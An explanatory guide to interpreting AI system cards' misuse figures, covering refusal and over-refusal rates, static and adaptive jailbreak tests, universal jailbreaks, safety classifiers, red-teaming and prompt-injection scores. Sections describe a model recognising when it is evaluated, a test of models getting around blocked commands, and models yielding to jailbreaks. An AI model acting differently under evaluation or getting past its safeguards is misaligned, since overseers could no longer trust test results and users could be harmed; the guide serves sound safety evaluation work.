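# Using system cards to compare how well AI models resist misuse

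## What a system card is and what its safety figures measure

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. It also gives figures on misuse, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. Two cards rarely measure the same thing, which complicates using these figures to judge which of two models is harder to misuse.

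Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a card "alongside each model release", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its cards on its *Deployment safety* site, along with addenda for smaller releases. It covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so the figures for one model may appear in another model's document. Google and Meta publish cards too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards, includes Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse models. California and the European Union now have transparency rules that concern what developers disclose.

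Model cards and system cards began small. CallSphere's *Model Cards and System Cards 2026* traces model cards to work by Mitchell and colleagues in 2018. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* tentatively dates the first system card to 2022, for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, followed by GPT-4's in March 2023. By 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* ran to about 80 pages and the Fable 5.1 card to more than 200. The Claude Fable 5 card reached 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from June 2026.

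A system card describes a product at release, and both the product and the card can change afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained six change-log entries in its first four weeks, including one that corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, two months after Fable 5 came out, the company changed the filters that handed biology questions to a less capable model. Such handovers fell by about 85% in the company's tests, which the card as first published in June could not reflect.

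### The two lines of defence

Developers defend a model against misuse in two places. The first is the model itself. During training, the developer uses examples of harmful requests to teach it to decline them or answer safely. For biology, OpenAI drew the GPT-5.6 training examples from real traffic and from invented threat scenarios covering a range of dangerous agents.

The second line of defense is built around the model in the finished product. It consists mainly of safety classifiers, separate AI components that monitor conversations and block or reroute dangerous exchanges. GPT-5.6 has several. In the family's two larger models, one kind reads the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a second check determines whether the content is harmful, then stops or resumes the answer.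 A fast classifier also flags any message that touches on biology or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high.

Account enforcement works over a longer period. A user who repeatedly tries to get dangerous help can trigger a review, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban the account. Access programmes loosen some of the blocks for vetted researchers and security professionals.

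Much of a product's behaviour can come from the classifiers around the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same trained model. Fable, the public version, has extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for approved customers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, most interfaces pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which answers instead.

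A model-level figure measures the trained model alone, with the outside safeguards switched off, while a system-level figure measures the model with its classifiers, monitors and product instructions in place. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card are model-level, and OpenAI says in the card that they measure only one layer of its defences. Such a figure can make a well-guarded product look weaker than it is, but it shows what protection remains if an attacker gets past the classifiers.

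### The basic measures

An invented example shows where the main figures come from. A tester writes 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on similar subjects, and sends them all to one model. The tester then sends each harmful request again with each of three known jailbreaks, which makes 600 attempts.

| What the tester sends | What happens | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests | The model declines or safely answers 190 | Refusal rate: 95% |
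| 200 harmless requests | The model declines 6 | Over-refusal rate: 3% |
| 600 jailbreak attempts | 48 attempts obtain forbidden help | Attack success rate per attempt: 8% |
| The same 600 attempts, counted by request | 36 of the 200 requests give way at least once | Attack success rate per request: 18% |

The refusal rate counts safe answers as well as outright refusals, so a model that answers a question about poisons with first-aid advice passes. Anthropic calls this measure the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the harm, and OpenAI's cards use "safe completion rate" or the label "not_unsafe".

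A model could reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing everything, but its over-refusal rate, the share of benign requests it wrongly refuses, would then also be 100%. The two rates can move separately. In OpenAI's tests, the refusal rate on severe biology requests fell slightly, from 96.1% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 94.3% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, while the over-refusal rate for biology fell from about 30% to about 1%.

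The last two rows of the table come from the same test, and both are correct. Their figures differ by more than a factor of two because the first counts attempts and the second counts requests. Readers need to know the unit to interpret an attack success rate, and the unit may also be a whole conversation. In its multi-turn tests, Anthropic passes a conversation only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI instead reports the share of individual messages that complied with policy. A conversation with one bad reply out of ten would fail by Anthropic's measure but be 90% compliant by OpenAI's. Some cards report a defender success rate, which is 82% when the attack success rate is 18%.

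All the invented figures so far are model-level. Suppose the developer now adds a classifier that catches 80% of the harmful answers. It blocks 8 of the 10 plain requests that got past the model's training, so the refusal rate rises from 95% to 99%. Real classifiers vary by subject. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 monitoring flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples in a deliberately difficult set, but 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The 99% figure also depends on the classifier doing as well on the cases that fooled the model as on all the others, and an attack that disguises its purpose may fool both. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, which makes such joint failures less likely but still possible.

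### Plain requests, static tests and adaptive tests

How a harmful request is presented matters as much as what it asks for. In the simplest test, the tester sends the request without disguising it. Leading models passed this kind of test almost perfectly some time ago. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model scored 100% in six of eight categories, and OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the test because it no longer distinguished between models. The replacement used longer and harder conversations modelled on real traffic. On requests about violent wrongdoing, the model scored 100% on the old set and 93.3% on the new one. Since the same model produced both scores, a drop from one card to the next may reflect only a harder set of questions.

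A static test uses the same fixed list of attack prompts for every model. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its plain test, and the model resisted in roughly 99% of cases. Known jailbreaks are relatively easy to resist because developers have had time to train against them. The static test for GPT-6 Astra is harder because AI attackers wrote the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were bound to score worse on prompts designed to defeat them, so the gap between those models and Astra overstates how much better Astra would resist new attacks. To partly guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training.

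In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the model's answers, as a determined person would. OpenAI runs attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts. Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model, tells the attacker when a safeguard has blocked it, and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation. In the invented example, an adaptive attacker that held one conversation for each of the 200 harmful requests might succeed on 70 of them, a success rate of 35%, compared with 18% in the static test.

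Adaptive tests come closer to real misuse than static ones, but their results are harder to compare. Testers can run the same static list of prompts on two models, whereas an adaptive result depends on the skill of the attacker, and each developer builds its own. A model that fails against a strong attacker 35% of the time may resist misuse better than one that fails against a weak attacker 20% of the time.

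### What makes a jailbreak universal

Attack success rates also don't measure how much work each success took. The attacker in the adaptive test succeeded on 70 requests, a rate of 35%. It may have needed a different attack for each request, or found one that worked on all 70. The rate would be the same, but a single attack that works on all 70 is far worse for the developer because anyone who obtains it can reuse it.

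A universal jailbreak is one that works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI concentrates on these in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an intruder who had to find a new jailbreak for every exchange would need far more effort and get worse results. Some jailbreaks are more universal than others, and developers do not share a threshold for calling one universal. OpenAI first asks its outside testers to show that a jailbreak produces forbidden output on multiple examples, then tries it on longer tasks. Anthropic treats breadth as one of four aspects of a jailbreak's severity, along with how much capability it adds, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it.

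A good universal jailbreak also preserves the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for such attacks on GPT-5.6 and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none, but this result covers one attack that OpenAI had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, though it had more inside information than an ordinary attacker would have.

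### The question to ask of two cards

To compare two released models using these figures, a reader needs a question that names the harm and the attacker, because "Which model is safer?" is too broad. For example, a reader could ask which model is harder for someone with a copied prompt to misuse for breaking into computer systems, or ask the same about a skilled group with weeks to spend.

The type of harm tested matters because the same model can resist misuse better on some subjects than on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn tests, the model improved on conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A newer model also may not resist misuse better than an older one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the two models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions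 in jailbreak resistance.

Published claims often identify the harm tested without fully describing the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not specify who the attackers were or how many tries they had. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between its own successive system cards, so comparisons between developers are harder still.

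The checks below are in order because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if two figures describe different kinds of product, working out the margin of error between them doesn't help.

1. Find each developer's figures for the harm in question, including any addenda and corrections.
2. Establish which version of the product each developer tested, and with which safeguards running.
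3. Compare the attacks, and how many attempts each attacker had.
4. Find out who or what judged the answers, and whether the gap between the models exceeds the margin of error.
5. Set refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones.
6. Look for outside tests that put both models under the same conditions.
7. Add the findings of government testers, of hired red teams (people who attack a system with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses) and of members of the public who claim a jailbreak.
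8. Decide how much weight the developer's own account can bear where nobody else has tested it.

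## Reading OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published misuse figures for its GPT-6 models in four documents between September and November 2026. It published the first, the GPT-6 Astra card, on September 3 and added an appendix on September 22 for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of those two models from October 7. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

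The Astra card is the best place to start because it explains how each test works. It covers harmful requests in the chapter on model safety and jailbreaks in the chapter on robustness. Biology, cybersecurity and the monitors around the model come much later, under "Safeguards" in the chapter on preparedness. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks.

### Conversations that earlier models handled badly

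The card's first misuse figures come from what OpenAI calls production benchmarks, sets of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. A score of 90% therefore means that the model still fails on a tenth of these hard conversations, not that one harmful request in ten gets through in ordinary use. Because the selection reflects where OpenAI's own models struggled, another developer's model could do well on these conversations and badly on ones that no GPT model struggled with.

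The score is the safe completion rate, and a response fails if the answer or any action breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains the approach, which was introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The paper opens with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a Fourth of July show or building explosives. A model trained only to comply or refuse must do one or the other, even though the user's intent is unclear. Safe-completion training aims for the most helpful answer within the safety limits, so an answer can pass while giving some help. OpenAI sets these limits, and a developer with stricter rules could fail the same answers.

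Astra performed on par with or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. "On par" can include small drops. In a related test with images, for example, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, though OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Other tests use conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. There are also tests in which the model acts through connected tools. OpenAI grades the model's actions in these tests as well as its final reply, since a model could take a harmful step and then write an acceptable message.

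OpenAI replaced its older "disallowed content" test of plain harmful requests with the production benchmarks once models were scoring close to 100% on the older test. For the same reason, it replaced StrongREJECT, an academic collection of known jailbreaks, with jailbreak sets written by AI attackers.

### The static jailbreak table

The static test uses jailbreak prompts that AI attackers, including OpenAI's red-teaming model GPT-Red, wrote to break earlier GPT models. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that each model resisted, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. All the figures are model-level.

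| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5 (8.3–14.9) | 12.1 (8.8–15.5) | 22.3 (18.1–26.5) | 38.0 (33.1–43.0) | 57.0 (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |
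| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

The last column contains the 91.5% and 59% figures that OpenAI announced before Astra's launch without describing the attackers. According to the system card, both come from fixed prompts, so they don't show how Astra would do against someone who keeps adjusting an attack.

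An interval shows roughly how far a score might have moved if OpenAI had drawn a different batch of prompts from the same attackers. The intervals are about as wide as 400 prompts per subject would produce. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance, though the choice of prompts inflates it. Comparing the three GPT-6 models with each other is fairer because all three came after the models the attackers targeted.

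Differences between high scores are easier to see in the failure rates. On high-risk biology, Astra failed to resist 2.7% of attacks, GPT-6 Sol 14.2% and Luna 26.2%. Sol failed about five times as often as Astra, and Luna nearly ten times as often.

The ranking also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Sol resisted more high-risk biology attacks than Luna, 85.8% against 73.8%, but fewer cybersecurity attacks, 79.8% against 87.5%. The two models' intervals don't overlap on either subject. Astra leads on every subject, but its cybersecurity interval overlaps with Luna's, so that lead is less certain. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

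### Many attempts by an adaptive attacker

OpenAI reports the result of its multi-turn adaptive test as a curve. One failure in *n* attempts counts as a defeat, so the score can only stay level or fall as *n* grows.

If a model resisted each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts were independent, it would resist all *n* attempts with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would then resist 10 in a row about 90% of the time, and 100 in a row about 37% of the time.

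Real attempts are not independent, so the whole curve is worth reading. Two hypothetical models that each resist 99% of single attempts would look equal in a table of single-attempt results. Suppose the first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while the second always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first will have failed at least once on about 63% of requests and the second on 1%.

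OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test. It calls this promising evidence that the training works on unfamiliar attacks, because it had kept these attackers out of training and they were quite different from those it trained against. Sol and Luna improved as well. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the October versions of both models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attempt budget OpenAI tested.

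The robustness chapter also contains some very high scores that are easy to mistake for jailbreak results. Astra's 99.79% is for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to redirect a model working for someone else. The user is the victim in that test, so the score doesn't show how the model responds to a user who wants harmful help. Astra's 99.99% comes from a test in which the user is the attacker, but the user is trying to override the developer's instructions, which may have nothing to do with dangerous subjects.

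### Refusals in biology and cybersecurity

The safeguards part of the card has separate refusal tests for biology and cybersecurity. The biology prompts come from red-teaming, from real traffic and from synthetic examples that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI divides the sensitive ones into severe requests and dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The cybersecurity test covers chats and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and can do harm through its actions. Some of those tasks are fully synthetic, and others are semi-synthetic, meaning OpenAI built them from records of real use.

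| Test (1 is the safest score) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Biology, dual-use requests | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Cybersecurity, chats from real use | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic agentic tasks | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Cybersecurity, semi-synthetic agentic tasks | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

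A refusal score close to 1 is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Astra and GPT-6 Sol both scored 0.998 on severe biology requests, but Astra resisted 98.2% of the severe biology jailbreaks and GPT-6 Sol only 81.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe biology requests and resisted 10.3% of the jailbreaks. The two tests use different prompts, so the difference between a model's two results isn't an exact measure of how much the jailbreaks weakened its safeguards.

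The cybersecurity figures are average scores, not refusal rates. Each run gets a score between 0 (clearly forbidden help) and 1 (a safe response). OpenAI averages these scores across several sources of prompts and gives each source equal weight, however many prompts it contains. An average of 0.97 could come from a few runs that scored 0 or from a larger number that scored slightly below 1.

In the chats, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.970 against 0.983, even though it resisted far more cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges modest regressions on this test for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so Astra's 1.3-point drop may be noise. In biology, Astra's gains came with slightly more refusals of harmless questions.

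Astra's rules can also vary by account. OpenAI can apply a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, under which Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests. Vetted security professionals get a looser boundary through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of cybersecurity requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. The model was the same throughout, so a stolen or misused Daybreak account would be a much bigger problem than the refusal figures for ordinary access suggest.

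### Tests of the misuse monitors

OpenAI tests its misuse monitors separately from the model. The test set combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitors to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples.

The result covers both stages of the monitor together. The fast classifier has to flag a conversation before the slower reasoning model can judge it, so the combined figure is lower than either stage would score alone. If each stage caught 95% of the dangerous material that reached it, the two together would catch about 90%.

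The card doesn't report how often the monitors catch conversations in which a jailbreak has worked on the model. Without that figure, a reader can't combine the monitors' miss rate with the model's failure rate to estimate how often an attack succeeds against the finished product.

### Red-teaming the model and safeguards together

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards running, which comes closer to testing the whole product. OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new ones. It concentrated on attacks that could work across many tasks.

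The old jailbreaks were not materially more effective than before. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured success on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Neither the cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier reports nor the systematic variations produced a successful exploit on this benchmark. The search for new techniques did find more jailbreaks, which got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and continues to test them against new and adapted attacks.

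The card gives neither the number of jailbreaks the automated search found nor a success rate, so the results can't be compared with another developer's percentage. They show that a well-equipped attacker could still get past Astra's combined defences before the last round of fixes. Four hired red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but the automated search is a reason not to treat that as proof that none existed.

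One measured part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one AI chip, in this case the equivalent of an Nvidia A100. The estimate counts the computing used to run Astra but leaves out the models that attacked it, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6, for which it reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers, such as GPT-Red, achieve more with the same computing budget.

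The figure also doesn't estimate what an outsider would need to spend, because much of the internal red-teaming used information that ordinary users can't see. Testers had access to Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and to OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

The GPT-6.2 models came out in November, less than eleven weeks after the first Astra card. The main change relevant to misuse was a drop in jailbreak resistance, which led OpenAI to adjust the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, who reviewed the new card, the adjustment only partly made up for the drop. A stricter boundary makes a model decline more kinds of request but doesn't necessarily make it harder to trick, so a jailbreak that worked before the change might still work afterwards. GPT-6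 Astra's 97.3% on high-risk biology jailbreaks therefore shouldn't be applied to GPT-6.2 Astra.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a related weakness in an early version of the model. It had access to several variants before release, some with safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test consisting of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the biology classifiers off, the early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

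The variants with full production safeguards refused every time, both before and after the fix. If SecureBio had tested only those variants, it would have missed that one of the two lines of defence had almost disappeared.

The safeguards changed too. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity capability and given it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical", the higher level Astra had reached in September, and reports that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both 6.2 models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards may limit some vulnerability research and security testing.

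GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves more cautiously in tests than in use, its misuse figures would overstate how well it resists misuse in practice. The GPT-6.2 Astra card's jailbreak results are split between two sections of the part on safeguards, whereas the GPT-6 Astra card has a separate robustness chapter.

### OpenAI's own limits on comparison

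OpenAI ran most of its tests without the production safeguards. The main exceptions are the tests for users under 18, some of the conversations about self-harm and violence, the monitor tests and the red-teaming described above. OpenAI says classifiers and other protections make the real product much harder to jailbreak. The GPT-5.6 results support this, since the best universal jailbreak did far worse once the safeguards were on. But OpenAI reports results on the static jailbreak set only for the model without safeguards, so the size of the benefit for Astra is unknown.

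OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, which follows from how it chose the prompts. Astra's failure on 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't mean that 8.5% of real attackers succeed, and the figures don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gave dangerous biology help 94% of the time in ordinary use.

OpenAI's most important warning for comparison is that readers should generally not compare new scores with scores from earlier cards unless both appear in the same table, because it changes its policies, graders and test sets over time. One model name can also cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one from July that remained in the coding tool Codex and one from August for ChatGPT. The Astra card compares Astra with the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions OpenAI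 tested at launch.

The scores for severe biology requests changed noticeably within about two weeks. In the September appendix, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.998 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.943, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. In the October card, they scored 0.980 and 0.954, a gap of 2.6 points. OpenAI had updated GPT-6 Sol in between, which could explain its lower score but not the older model's higher one. OpenAI may have tested a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol or changed the test.

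Scores can also differ within a single document. One of the Astra card's alignment tests measures whether a model tries to get around a blocked command. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on this test was 5% in the main text and 7.3% in the appendix, after OpenAI had slightly updated the tests.

A reader comparing two OpenAI models should therefore take both scores from a table that includes both models. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, this means starting with the November card and using its score for the older model, even where the September card gives a different one.

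## Reading Anthropic's figures

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with one system card for both. The card is easier to interpret alongside four earlier cards for Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, all published since June. Anthropic recommends Fable for the hardest technical work and Opus for most everyday tasks.

Anthropic's summaries mostly compare a model with its predecessor, whereas OpenAI often puts several models in one table. For example, Anthropic measured Opus 5 against Opus 4.8, and then Opus 5.5 against Opus 5. Slight declines in successive cards can add up to a larger one that doesn't appear in any single card.

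The misuse results in the new card are spread over several chapters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order. Chapter 2 covers biology, chapter 3 cybersecurity, chapter 4 harmful requests and conversations, and chapter 5 agents.

Much of the biology chapter measures what the model can do, not what it refuses to do. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A higher figure means that a safeguard failure could do more harm, but it doesn't show how often safeguards fail.

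### One model with two sets of safeguards

Like the 5.1 pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A reader therefore needs to know which of the two a figure describes.

For the 5.1 card, Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests on Mythos 5.1. In biology and cybersecurity, the results probably understate how well Fable 5.1 resists misuse, because Fable's extra classifiers would block some of the answers Mythos gave. Those classifiers have little effect on subjects such as self-harm or surveillance, so the Mythos results there should apply to Fable almost unchanged.

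Readers of the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, could easily confuse scores measured with safeguards and scores measured without them. The scores come from models with their safeguards on unless labeled otherwise. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the 76.3% in the Fable 5.2 column is labeled as Mythos 5.2's score. The Opus 5.5 score in the same row, 67.6%, comes from a run without safeguards.

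Both scores measure skill at cybersecurity tasks. They don't show what an ordinary Fable user could get, since the classifiers send many of these requests to an older model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to make little difference to ordinary scientific work.

Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card in June, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. A changelog at the front of the card lists the corrections. A copy saved on the first day would still have the wrong labels.

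Results also depend on how people access the model. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance. Developers who use the API, the interface for building other products, can leave these instructions out. In its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the claude.ai instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A result from claude.ai may therefore overstate how well the same model resists misuse in another company's product.

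### Single requests and longer conversations

On single harmful requests, Opus 5 had a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. A small drop in an overall rate can hide a large drop in one area. If a test had equal numbers of requests in ten areas, a ten-point drop in one area would lower the overall rate by only one percentage point. The rate for illegal substances is therefore a better guide to drug-related misuse than the overall rate.

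In the multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its other results changed little. It did about as well as Opus 5 on child safety and mental health, and slightly worse on election integrity, though that difference was within the margin of error.

A pass rate can also miss changes in how much detail a model gives. Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests overall, but Anthropic found that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Harm reduction means helping people who will take a risk anyway do so more safely, for example by warning a drug user about lethal combinations. Some detail is necessary, but too much could amount to instructions.

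Anthropic introduced new multi-turn tests for election integrity with Opus 5 and counted borderline responses as well as failed ones. Opus 5 produced fewer of both than Opus 4.8. The borderline count shows whether a model passes comfortably or only just, which a simple pass rate can't.

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic also reports regressions on suicide and self-harm and says the model has room to improve on child safety. Fable's extra classifiers focus on biology and cybersecurity, so they are unlikely to make up for either weakness. Fable 5 could therefore be very hard to misuse for a cyberattack but handle a conversation about self-harm worse than an older model.

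### Malicious coding and agent tasks

Anthropic also tests models as agents. It tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its coding tool, and in settings where the model controls a computer. Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results are close to model-level figures.

Opus 5.5 helped with dual-use and benign security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. One explanation is that the model became more willing to help with security work whether or not the purpose was legitimate. A reader needs both results to see that, without its safeguards, the model had become both more useful to defenders and easier to misuse.

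In the finished product, the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, so they could block many of the malicious requests that the model itself no longer refuses. But because the model refuses less, the product depends more on its classifiers. An attacker who got past them would meet less resistance from Opus 5.5 than from the other models in the test.

Another test measures how effectively a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5, which has reduced safety training and is more willing to follow harmful instructions. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Since the variant was made less likely to refuse, its score doesn't measure how often the released model would agree to run such a campaign. But its capability makes the decline in multi-turn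 conversations about influence operations more serious, because the model could do more with the requests it accepts.

The agent chapter also covers prompt injection. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every such evaluation in the card, but Anthropic found it more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Like OpenAI's prompt injection scores, these results concern attacks on the user, so they shouldn't count towards a comparison of misuse by the user.

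### What the cyber classifiers should block

What it means to say that nobody has broken a classifier depends on what the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after a temporary withdrawal. It then published a detailed list of the cybersecurity uses that the model's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, divided into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
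|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
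| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third row the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block some harmless work to catch more dangerous requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than earlier models. It also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider one while it works to reduce false alarms.

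Because Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests only as a precaution, the jailbreaks that get past it vary in severity. One attacker might obtain only a scan of public systems, which Anthropic doesn't consider highly concerning, while another might obtain working ransomware. Both would count equally in a simple tally of successful jailbreaks.

The boundary between the second and third categories also moves as other AI models improve. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix the ones they can. If only Fable could find a flaw in June, but several other models could find it by December, helping to find it would move from high risk to low risk even though Fable hadn't changed.

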